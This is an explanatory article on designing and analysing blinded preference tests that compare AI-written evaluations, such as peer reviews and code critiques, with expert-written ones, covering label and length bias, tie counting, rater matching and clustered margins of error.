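# Blinded preference tests of automated evaluations against expert-written evaluations

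## What is compared, and why experts are asked to choose

An automated evaluation is an AI system's written assessment of a piece of work, such as a review of a scientific paper or a critique of a computer program. A blinded preference test is one way to judge how good such assessments are. Experts read an automated evaluation alongside one that a human specialist wrote about the same work, and choose the one they prefer without being told which is which.

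Much of this testing concerns peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. Submissions are growing faster than the number of reviewers, and AI systems already write many of the reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Detection software had labelled 21% of them as AI-generated.

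One blinded test took place at Harvard University, where faculty members can send a draft paper to rapidPeer, a service that pays a specialist from another institution to read the whole draft and write at least a page and a half of suggestions. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares these reviews with reviews of the same drafts by an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Former journal editors judged pairs of reviews, one by a specialist and one by the AI, in a side-by-side web interface that hid the sources (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

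The draft in this case is the *item*, the work being evaluated. The specialist's review is the *expert-written evaluation*. Each editor is a *rater*, someone who compares or scores the evaluations but wrote neither of them. In a *paired comparison*, a rater sees two evaluations of one item and picks the better one or calls a tie. A source's *win rate* is the share of paired comparisons in which raters prefer its evaluation.

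### Why there is no answer key

Some claims in a review can be checked, such as a complaint that two numbers in a table do not add up. It is harder to tell whether the review found the problems that matter, because nobody has a complete list of the paper's problems to compare it against.

Reviews can be hard to rank even after someone has checked every claim in them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other raises two minor quibbles and makes no errors. The first is arguably more useful, but that is a judgement about what the reader needs, which can't be read off a list of true and false claims.

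Expert verdicts also make a poor answer key, because experts disagree so much. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (26%). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Both results are better than chance, but not by a wide margin, since two committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2014 rate, would have disagreed on about 36%.

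Waiting a few years does not show which evaluations were right either. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations to the 414 accepted papers they could trace from 2014 and found no significant correlation with reviewers' scores (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Scores and citations did correlate among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Citations are a crude measure of worth in any case. Even perfect agreement between the two committees would not have proved them right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both select papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but wrong.

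### Why raters compare instead of scoring

A researcher without a key can still ask experts what they think. The obvious way is to have them score each evaluation separately, say from 1 to 10. The trouble is that people use scales differently. Cortes and Lawrence split each score that a NeurIPS reviewer gave a paper into three parts:

score = *f* + *b* + *ε*

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers of the paper see in it, *b* is the reviewer's tendency to score high or low, and *ε* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The same arithmetic applies when one rater scores two evaluations of an item. The difference between the scores is (*f*₁ − *f*₂) + (*ε*₁ − *ε*₂). Because *b* appears in both scores and cancels, a harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree on which evaluation is better. McAleese and colleagues chose comparison for the related reason that human ratings are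 more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones.

The opinion *ε* does not cancel, and it is a larger problem than scoring habits. In the NeurIPS scores, the variance was 1.28 for shared quality *f*, 0.24 for scoring habits *b* and 1.27 for *ε*. Scoring habits therefore made up less than a tenth of the total, while personal opinion contributed about as much as shared quality. Those figures describe scores for papers, and the proportions may differ for raters of reviews. Still, a comparison removes only the disagreement that comes from scoring habits. It replaces the missing answer key with another expert's judgement, which is also partly personal opinion.

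A choice also gives less information than a score. A rater who finds both reviews useless still picks one or calls a tie, so the win rate looks the same as if both had been excellent.

A preference test needs a stated rule for counting ties, because the rule can change the result substantially. Suppose raters make ten paired comparisons, prefer the automated evaluation in five, prefer the expert-written one in two and call three ties. The automated evaluation's win rate is 65% if a tie counts as half a win, 71% if ties are dropped, and 50% if only outright wins count. Under the last rule, the result could be reported as the AI system failing to win a majority.

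### Two meanings of "double-blind"

Preferences are subjective, so a rater's beliefs about the source of each evaluation can change which one they prefer. The usual protection is blinding. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the standard guidance on reporting randomised trials, defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people it might influence, and stresses its value when outcomes are subjective. A preference test is *blinded* when nobody tells the raters which evaluation came from the AI system.

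"Double-blind" is a less helpful term because it has different meanings in trials and in peer review. In the trial sense, neither the raters nor the people running a preference test would know the source of each evaluation. In peer review, it means that the author and reviewer cannot see each other's identities, but the editor can see both. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023) calls this "double anonymized" instead.

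One study can use "blind" in both senses. King and Worthington describe rapidPeer's reviews as double-blind, in the peer-review sense, and their judges' verdicts as blind, in the trial sense. But a test that compares double-blind reviews is not blinded if its raters see labels showing who or what wrote each one.

Even in medicine, "double-blind" is used loosely. According to the CONSORT guidance, a survey of the people behind 200 trials reported as double-blind found 18 different combinations of groups who had actually been blinded. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, propose dropping terms like "single-blind" and "double-blind" and having researchers state who was blinded, to what, by what method, and whether the blinding worked. That advice also suits tests of automated evaluations, where the people who prepare the texts and analyse the choices may know the sources even if the raters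 do not.

### Match, preference and help

The claim that an AI system reviews as well as an expert can mean that its evaluation matches the scores experts give, that experts prefer its evaluation to one by a specialist, or that its evaluation helps someone do something better, such as improve a paper or catch a mistake.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reviews can reach the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems, so a matching score is little guide to the text that an author receives. A reviewer can also be a poor judge of what grade a paper deserves and still write comments that people like to receive. Baumann and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.15, between AI reviewers' scores and human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at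 Scale* (2026) reports on the AAAI-26 conference, which added an AI review to the human reviews of each paper. In a survey that drew 5,834 responses, respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. These results come from different conferences and different AI systems, and the AAAI-26 survey was not a blinded test because the AI reviews were labelled.

The preferred review may also not be the more helpful one. Experts can prefer a long, well-organised review that tells the author nothing new to a curt one that identifies a fatal error and saves a year of work. Finding out which review helped more requires following the author afterwards. King and Worthington state that they did not measure how far revisions improved the papers.

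### The 2024 study of code critiques

OpenAI ran an early and unusually detailed test of this kind, which shows that the three questions can have different answers. The company trains its models partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters find mistakes harder to spot as the answers improve. To help the raters, McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of computer code.

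The items were ChatGPT answers that consisted largely of Python code. Some contained bugs that an earlier rater had noticed. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into others and recorded what they had done, which gave the researchers a partial answer key. The contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training also wrote the expert critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals.

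Raters came from the same pool, and none rated a critique of their own. Each rater saw a description of the known bug and four critiques of one answer at once, without knowing the critiques' sources. They scored every critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the known bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, how concise it was, and how good it was overall relative to the others. Preferences came from these scores, so a critique with a 5 overall beat one with a 4, and a tie counted as half a win.

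On bugs that people had already noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%; the customary 95% interval would be wider, roughly 58% to 67%. On inserted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time. Win rates depend on which items are tested, and these two differ because inserted bugs are harder for people to find and CriticGPT had trained mostly on code that contained them.

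The result also depends on which humans the AI system is compared with. McAleese and colleagues claimed only that their reviewers were a representative sample of the contractors OpenAI used, not that they were the best available. They attributed the contractors' weaker performance mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the tasks.

Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Critiques that made more claims tended to catch more real bugs but also to invent more false ones, a tradeoff that the overall preference does not show. Raters were instructed to favour critiques that were accurate, complete and concise, so each had to decide how heavily to penalise a false alarm. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed much more on whether a critique had caught the known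 bug, which they could check against the partial key.

The results were mixed on whether the critiques helped people. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone, and raters preferred the assisted critiques in 60.4% of comparisons. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes this as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time. The figure measures other contractors' preferences, so "outperform" overstates the result.

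A more direct test used programming problems with known correct solutions. Contractors saw two solutions to each problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, along with a model-written critique of each. They had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The test used an early version of the critic on problems chosen to be hard, and the researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power to find the bugs, so the result does not negate the gains in critique-writing. It does show that a preference for critiques on one set of tasks is weak evidence that they will help on another.

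The evaluations have since grown from comments on short pieces of code to reviews of entire papers. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first credible full-length AI reviews to around 2023. The models that write these reviews are now far stronger than the GPT-4 generation behind CriticGPT.

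## How a blinded preference test is set up

The choice of bugs greatly affected the win rate in OpenAI's test of code critiques. Researchers make many such choices before rating begins, and most of them can change the result.

Three published protocols illustrate these choices. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had experts compare literature reviews, which are surveys of a research field, written by AI systems and by people. *EGTR-Review* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes peer reviews, but only against other AI systems. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of hospital stays written by one language model before and after training with a method called VERI-DPO. None of the three compares automated evaluations of someone's work with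 expert-written ones, but the steps are the same.

### Choosing the items

Researchers who pick items by hand can unintentionally choose ones that suit their system. Random sampling prevents this. Qiu and colleagues drew 30 papers at random from a test set with roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected submissions. In *TreeReview*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) also balanced acceptances and rejections when they chose 80 papers to test another AI reviewer, and they varied the topics as much as they could. Without that balance, a sample might consist mostly of weak papers with obvious faults and provide little evidence of how a reviewer handles strong ones. But a half-and-half sample doesn't match the mix of submissions a real conference receives, so the win rate may be different for that mix.

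Liu and colleagues had automated scores for all their summaries before the human test began. They sampled the 50 pairs without using those scores, so that they could not pick the cases where the new version already looked best. They also spread the pairs over all 20 patients in the test set, two or three to a patient, so that one unusual patient could not dominate the results.

Published papers pose a further problem because their human reviews are often online. An AI system that can search the web might find those reviews and repeat them. Qiu and colleagues kept reviews, author replies, ratings and decisions out of their system's search results, though they concede that traces could remain in other discussions of a paper. The reviews may also be in a model's training data, which filtering search results doesn't fix. Unpublished drafts, like those King and Worthington used at Harvard, are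 safer to use.

### Choosing the human comparator

A win rate against human reviewers is hard to interpret without knowing which reviewers the AI was compared with. Kim and colleagues asked scientists whether AI reviews of a paper were at least as good as particular human reviews of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the lowest-rated human reviewer on 73.4% of papers, but the top-rated one on only 48.6%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the figure against the top-rated reviewer was 30.3%. These figures count ties as wins for the AI, so they would be lower if each tie counted as half a win.

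An average reviewer is the right comparison if the AI system would replace whoever normally does the job. Researchers can sample reviews from a conference's records, but recent records include many AI-written reviews, as Baumann and colleagues found at ICLR 2026. A careless sample could therefore lead them to compare one AI system with another. Older reviews avoid that problem but are more likely to be in a model's training data.

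Comparing an AI system with the best available reviewer is a harder test than comparing it with a typical one, and losing to the best reviewer doesn't show that the AI is worse than the reviews people usually get. If the best review is chosen by its ratings, it may have come out on top partly because it had a generous rater. Using the same ratings to compare it with the AI's review then biases the result in favor of the human.

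Some researchers commission new reviews, which lets them control the reviewers' time and instructions. But these reviewers know they are being studied, which can change how they work. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski recruited 60 people to review manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. They told half the reviewers that AI might augment their reviews, whether or not it did. That half's reviews averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the others. If that difference is real, one sentence in the instructions raised the human benchmark by more than the gap between several of the systems in the study.

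### Producing the automated evaluations

The expert and the automated system should work from the same materials and towards the same goal. The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested could open a paper's full source and code and search the literature. If the human reviewers had only a PDF, a win for the AI would partly reflect better access. An expert can also have an advantage, such as knowing that the author wants help with a grant deadline when the system's prompt is only "review this paper".

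Selection among drafts is easier to overlook. A human reviewer usually writes one review, while a researcher can generate several automated ones and keep the best. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection on summaries of patient records. In their original model's summaries, 10.7% of claims contradicted the patient's record, according to their own automated checker. When they generated eight summaries and kept the one that scored best on the same checker, the figure fell to 3.4%. A separate check by GPT-4o found a smaller but still considerable drop, from 11.6% to 8.3%. Choosing the best of several drafts is legitimate if the product also works that way. Otherwise, the test measures the researcher's selection as well as the system's writing.

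### Why hiding the label matters

Hiding the source from raters requires more than deleting a name, because headings, formatting, stock phrases and opening lines such as "Here is the rewritten version:" can also identify an AI system. If raters learn the source, it may influence how they judge the text.

To measure a label effect, researchers have to show the same text under different labels. As *Know Your Author* (2026) points out, much of the evidence for an "AI penalty" compares different texts by humans and AI systems, so it mixes people's beliefs about authorship with real differences in the writing.

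Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, separated the two using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in each of the same styles. They kept whatever it wrote, apart from obvious leftovers such as the opening line above. Then 556 people each saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage from each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no labels and no mention of AI, another saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

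| Labels shown | People choosing the AI text | AI models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people had a small but significant preference for GPT-4's passages, which disappeared when the passages had true labels. The gap between true and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the AI models, so AI judges would need blinding too.

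The labels in this experiment went beyond "human" and "AI", because one of them named Queneau, a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and found a similar effect, but only with AI models as raters. Some of the shift among people may therefore reflect respect for Queneau. The 13.7-point figure also should not be assumed to hold for other tests, because literary style is more a matter of taste than the merits of a peer review.

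Studies of feedback to students mostly find that visible labels favour human feedback over AI feedback. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes an experiment by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students rated AI feedback less favourably once they learned its source, especially on how genuine it seemed. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) cites a study in which 73% preferred the message labelled as a teacher's, but its literature review also includes research in which students trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's. According to *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), some experiments with news and other online text find that an AI label lowers ratings, while others find no significant effect. Because the effect of labels varies, researchers can't use a standard correction to remove it from the results of a test with visible labels.

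Telling raters that AI might be involved can affect their scores. Livaudais and Iourovitski had 73 other participants rate the finished reviews, and told half of them that AI might be involved. The informed half gave a mean score of 3.0 out of 5, against 3.7 for the rest. They marked down human and AI work together, and nobody had labelled individual reviews, so this is not strictly a label effect. The informed raters also had to spot the AI reviews, which may by itself have made them more critical. The study used a convenience sample, did not account for several reviews being about the same manuscript, and included an AI tool that the researchers were developing.

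A paired comparison cancels out anything that lowers both reviews' scores equally, such as a rater's general harshness. But a rater who knows that AI may be involved can look for the review that seems machine-written and mark only that one down, which the comparison doesn't cancel out.

### When style or length gives the source away

How often raters recognise AI writing varies widely. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) found that students in a writing course identified the source of their feedback every time, while students in an operating systems course did so 69.58% of the time. The paper attributes the perfect score to stark differences in tone, depth and relevance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several studies in which experts did little better than guess. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.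 Livaudais and Iourovitski's raters were correct 39% of the time.

The low figures may understate how often raters in a preference test can identify the automated evaluation. Some of the studies in the systematic review had only seven or eight raters. Many also showed people one text at a time, or texts such as abstracts and personal statements that follow a strict form. A rater in a preference test sees two evaluations of the same item together, and only has to notice which sounds more like a chatbot. Someone who judges twenty pairs may also learn a pattern, for example that one evaluation in every pair has bold headings.

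If raters recognize which evaluation is automated and which was written by an expert, this affects their preference just as a label would. Style and length can distort preferences even when raters can't tell, because people may prefer a longer or smoother text.

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this for length in a randomised trial at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. They chose ten reviews of ten papers and made a longer version of each by hand, taking care to add nothing useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied the paper's abstract, turned section headings into introductory sentences and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as prose. The average review grew from 268 words to 755.

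Goldberg and colleagues used 458 raters who had reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference and had not seen the original reviews. They assigned each rater one paper close to the rater's own work and randomly chose whether to show the short or the long version of the review. The raters also had the paper, and did not know that the study was about length. They gave the short versions a mean score of 3.73 on a 7-point scale and the long versions 4.29.

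The researchers also calculated a statistic that resembles a win rate:

*τ* = P(long scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal)

*τ* is the chance that a randomly chosen rater of the long version of a review gave it a higher score than a randomly chosen rater gave the short version, with ties counting half. If padding made no difference, *τ* would be 0.5. It was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.69. Raters in the OpenAI study preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones at almost the same rate, 62.8%, so padding alone can give an advantage about that large.

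Padding raised the reviews' scores even when raters judged each quality separately. On 5-point scales, the padded reviews gained 0.83 points for covering what a review should, 0.37 for being constructive, 0.31 for supporting their claims and 0.25 for understanding the paper. The gain for coverage is perhaps understandable, since a longer review looks more complete, but copying the abstract doesn't show that the reviewer understood the paper better.

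There are two reasons not to apply the 0.64 directly to a preference test. First, the trial nearly tripled the length, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 were about a fifth longer than the rest, averaging 507 words against 424. The reviews they generated themselves, with a prompt that asked for a detailed structure, averaged 1,341 words, so a large gap is easy to create. Second, each rater in the trial saw only one version, so the trial does not show whether seeing two reviews side by side would make padding easier to spot or make the short one look thin.

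### Three remedies

Researchers can ask raters to guess the source, then check whether those who recognised the AI text chose differently from those who didn't. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared AI-written answers with real ones from an online forum. They said which answer looked more like a real user's and, separately, which one they would endorse.

However, the students saw both questions on the same page, and the first prompts the suspicion that blinding is meant to prevent. It is safer to ask for guesses after a rater has made every choice, but the guesses are still hard to interpret. If raters dislike the texts they think are AI-written, the belief may have caused the dislike, or they may have guessed that a machine wrote a text because they already disliked it. Researchers can also use the guesses only to check whether blinding failed, not to fix it.

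Another remedy is to rewrite both texts in one style, usually by giving a language model the same instructions for each. This removes phrasing and formatting that could reveal the source, as well as any advantage from smoother prose. King and Worthington ran a rewriting check on the Harvard reviews. Rewriting can also change the substance. A model may drop a technical caveat or turn an expert's cryptic but correct remark into a clear but wrong one, so somebody has to compare the rewritten texts with the originals. Whether to rewrite also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Authors would receive the original review, so if the AI system's version is easier to follow, rewriting removes a real benefit from the comparison.

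Researchers can also match the texts for length, either by giving both sides the same word limit beforehand or by analysing only pairs of similar length afterwards. In another part of their study, Goldberg and colleagues compared favourable with unfavourable reviews, using only pairs in which the longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter. Baumann and colleagues analysed how similar reviews are to each other, then repeated the analysis using only reviews of 261 to 672 words, a range in which human and AI reviews overlapped.

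A review may be longer because the reviewer found more problems, so matching has the same drawback as rewriting. Liu and colleagues' raters preferred summaries from a model whose output was about 16% longer than the original model's and, by the automated counts, contained more claims that the patient's record supported. The raters may have rewarded the extra information, the extra length or both, and their choices alone don't show which. A word limit set in advance is fairer than discarding pairs later, since it requires both reviewers to decide what matters most, but it makes the test less like ordinary practice if human reviewers normally write as much as they like.

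No single remedy covers everything, so it makes sense to test the original texts first, since people would use those, and then repeat part of the test with rewritten or length-matched versions. Style and length are unlikely to explain a preference that persists in the repeat test. If the preference disappears, the raters may have liked the presentation more than the advice.

### Order on the screen

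People may favour a text because of where it appears. In a large set of human comparisons of AI answers, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1% difference in preference towards the second response, perhaps because raters remembered it better. If a test always showed the automated evaluation second, the same bias would make the automated evaluations look better than they were.

Zhao and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both randomised the order of the texts in each pair. This works well over thousands of comparisons, but a small test can end up unbalanced. With 50 pairs and a coin toss for each, there is about a one in five chance that one source is on the same side at least 30 times. Liu and colleagues avoided this by balancing the order for each of their two raters. They also showed each pair to the two raters in opposite orders, so that any preference the raters shared for the left-hand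 text would cancel out.

Researchers can check whether order affects the raters by showing some pairs twice, with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large study of AI answers in several languages, did this with a random 10% of comparisons, and the human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. Position seems to be a smaller problem for people than length or labels, and it is the easiest of the three to prevent.

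### Matching raters to items

A rater who doesn't know the field can't tell whether a criticism is important, or even true, and has to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 people who had written AI papers. Each filled in a questionnaire about their research areas, their publications and at least five papers they knew well, and the researchers used the answers to assign topics. Raters could look up citations while they judged, and had to give written reasons. The researchers told them not to reward fluent writing, long reference lists or generic suggestions for future work.

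Goldberg and colleagues matched raters to papers automatically by comparing each paper's text with that of the rater's own publications. This method scales better than a questionnaire, but similar vocabulary is only a rough sign of expertise.

The raters' type of expertise also matters. Liu and colleagues used two researchers who specialised in clinical text and medical reports, not practising clinicians. They could check a summary against the patient's record, but their ratings don't establish whether a doctor taking over the patient's care would want that summary. Liu and colleagues call for larger studies with physicians before anyone uses the system in a hospital.

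Authors know their own papers best, but they are biased raters of the reviews because they prefer favourable ones. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs in which an author had rated one review that recommended accepting the paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The two reviews were of similar length, and people other than the authors had given them similar marks for quality. The authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the 7-point scale. If an AI reviewer produces more favourable reviews than human reviewers do, authors may therefore prefer them for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. The former editors who served as raters at Harvard did not have an author's stake in the papers.

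### Wording the question

Raters who are asked only "Which review is better?" have to decide for themselves what a review is for. One may consider how well it helps an author revise the paper, and another how well it helps an editor decide whether to accept it. Zhao and colleagues asked a more specific question: which draft a researcher would "prefer to use as a starting point" for a literature review. They also asked separately about coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure and suggestions for research.

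Separate questions show the reasons for an overall verdict and any weaknesses that the verdict alone would hide. In one case, an expert preferred one draft on medical image analysis to another on every question except structure. The preferred draft covered more ground and linked its points to clinical risks, but it was less well organised.

The choice of questions can also favor a system. Qiu and colleagues asked seven questions: whether a review was specific to the paper, useful, grounded in evidence, traceable to particular passages, deep, comprehensive and better overall. They had designed their own system to ground its comments in evidence and tie them to passages. Against its strongest rival, TreeReview, it scored 65.0% on evidence and 67.5% on traceability, but 58.0% overall. A headline based on the traceability score would mainly have shown that the system did what it was designed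 to do.

Asking raters more questions doesn't always provide more information, because an overall impression can influence every answer. Zhao and colleagues told raters to judge each question independently, but the ranking of systems by overall usefulness was still almost identical to the ranking by structure (a correlation of 0.99) and close to the ranking by coverage (0.90). The best systems may have been best at everything, but padding can also raise the scores on separate questions together, as it did for all four criteria in the lengthened-review trial.

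### Allowing ties

If a test doesn't allow ties, raters must choose even when they see no difference. Some of those choices will be noise, but others reveal a slight preference that a rater would not otherwise have reported. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

If researchers allow ties, they need to know whether a rater means that both texts are good, that both are useless, or that the rater can't tell. Zhao and colleagues let raters answer A, B, "Tie" or "Both Bad". The last answer records that neither text is acceptable, which a choice between A and B would hide. Raters don't reliably report this without being asked. In *PARIKSHA*, people picked a winner 53% of the time even when both answers contained invented content.

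*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) gives another reason not to read a tie as proof of equal quality. It examined public websites where users compare answers from two AI models and where 30–40% of comparisons end in a draw. These sites usually adjust their ratings as if a draw meant the models were equally strong. Ignoring draws when adjusting the ratings made them 1–3% better at predicting later results.

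*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed data from one such website, Chatbot Arena, and found that ties were more common between models of similar strength. Dropping ties therefore removes much of the evidence that two models are close in strength, and the paper describes the estimate made without them as a best case for how easily a test can tell two systems apart.

The three protocols count ties differently, and under any rule readers need the number of ties to interpret the result. Qiu and colleagues gave each side half a point for a tie, so their 58.0% against TreeReview could come from 58 wins and 42 losses in every hundred comparisons, or from 16 wins, no losses and 84 ties. Liu and colleagues reported the counts. On factual accuracy, their raters preferred the new version 56 times and the old one 18 times, with 26 ties or other answers. The new version's share is 75.7%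 without those 26, or 69% if each counts as half a win. Zhao and colleagues split ties when they ranked the systems, but left them out of their best-known result, that AI systems won only 23.0% of contests against human drafts (208 of 904).

### Fixing the analysis beforehand

If researchers wait until they have seen the data to decide which questions to emphasise, how to count ties and whether to exclude doubtful raters, they can reach a favourable result without fabricating anything. Suppose two systems are equally good and raters answer seven unrelated questions about them, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one question shows a "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Real questions overlap, so the true risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

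Liu and colleagues chose factual accuracy in advance as the primary endpoint, the result by which they would mainly judge the test. The secondary endpoints were how well the summaries preserved important information and which draft the raters preferred overall. They then applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test several results at once, and all three results met it. With three results, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05.

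Liu and colleagues scored each judgement as +1 for the new version, −1 for the old one and 0 for no preference, then averaged the scores for each patient before doing any statistics. This was right because the 100 judgements (two raters on 50 pairs) concerned only 20 patients, and judgements about the same patient are not independent. Treating them as independent would have made the result look more certain than it was. The mean for factual accuracy was +0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.17 to +0.59. The new version was clearly ahead, but with so few patients the size of its lead remained uncertain.

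## How disagreement among raters changes what a win rate means

Liu and colleagues averaged their scores for each patient because judgements about the same patient tend to be alike. Judgements by the same rater also tend to be alike, and most tests have far fewer raters than items. If three experts together give automated evaluations a win rate of 65%, all three may favour them mildly, or one may favour them strongly while another doesn't favour them at all. The second case gives much less reason to expect that a fourth expert would favour them.

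### Margins of error for the same win rate

An invented test makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Experts A, B and C each judge the same 40 pairs, choosing between an automated and an expert-written evaluation of one item, with no ties. A prefers the automated evaluation in 34 pairs, B in 26 and C in 18. That is 78 of 120 judgements, or 65%. Their choices fall into six patterns:

| Expert A chose | Expert B chose | Expert C chose | Number of pairs |
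|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Automated | Automated | 17 |
| Automated | Automated | Expert-written | 7 |
| Automated | Expert-written | Automated | 1 |
| Automated | Expert-written | Expert-written | 9 |
| Expert-written | Automated | Expert-written | 2 |
| Expert-written | Expert-written | Expert-written | 4 |

The simplest margin of error treats all 120 judgements as independent. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result from its true value, is then

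√(0.65 × 0.35 / 120) = 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 56% to 74%. That would be the right interval if 120 different experts had each judged a different pair. In fact there were three experts, and they all judged the same 40 pairs.

Three judgements of one pair carry less information than judgements of three different pairs. If one review in a pair is plainly better, all three experts will probably choose it, and the third vote adds little to the first two. In the invented data, the average correlation between two experts' choices on the same pair is about 0.4. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of AI models' cultural values, gives a formula by the survey statistician Kish for the resulting loss of information, called the *design effect*:

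design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1) = 1 + 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 1.8

Here *ρ* is the correlation and *m* is the number of judgements per pair. The 120 judgements carry as much information as about 67 independent ones (120 divided by 1.8). The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.8, to 5.8 points, and the interval widens to about 54% to 76%. The design effect would be 1 with no correlation, leaving the standard error and interval unchanged, and 3 with perfect correlation, making the 120 judgements equivalent to 40 independent ones.

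Researchers can also calculate the standard error without the formula, by averaging the three votes on each pair and working from the 40 averages, much as Liu and colleagues did with patients. The standard error here is 5.6 percentage points, which gives the same interval of 54% to 76% after rounding. The interval estimates how often these three experts would prefer the automated evaluation if they judged many more pairs of the same kind.

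The correction is modest because each pair has only three judgements, but it can be much larger when many judgements belong to one group, or *cluster*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on a reading test for AI models that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. Methods that correct for clusters are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, slightly more than the 40 pairs in the invented test. It reports that, with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8–12% of the time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends reporting the number of clusters and the correlation within them so that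 readers can judge the correction.

### Would other experts agree?

An AI company or a journal usually wants to know what experts in a field would prefer, so A, B and C matter mainly as a sample of those experts. That sample has only three observations: 85%, 65% and 45%.

The mean is still 65%. The standard deviation of the three figures is 20 points, so the standard error of the mean is 20/√3, or 11.5 points. With so few experts, that standard error is a rough estimate, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. Calculating the mean uses up one of the three degrees of freedom, and the correct multiplier for the remaining two is 4.30. The interval therefore extends almost 50 points either way, from 15% to 115%.

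A win rate can't exceed 100%, so this calculation is too crude to use as it stands. Repeating it with log-odds, a scale that keeps percentages between 0 and 100, gives a range of about 16% to 96%. That range is too wide to establish whether most experts in the field would prefer the automated evaluations to the expert-written ones.

The spread between the experts is also unlikely to be luck. A and C chose differently on 16 pairs, and A chose the automated evaluation every time. If they had the same taste, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 16 going the same way would be about 1 in 33,000. A and C want different things from an evaluation, and three experts are too few to show which of them is more typical.

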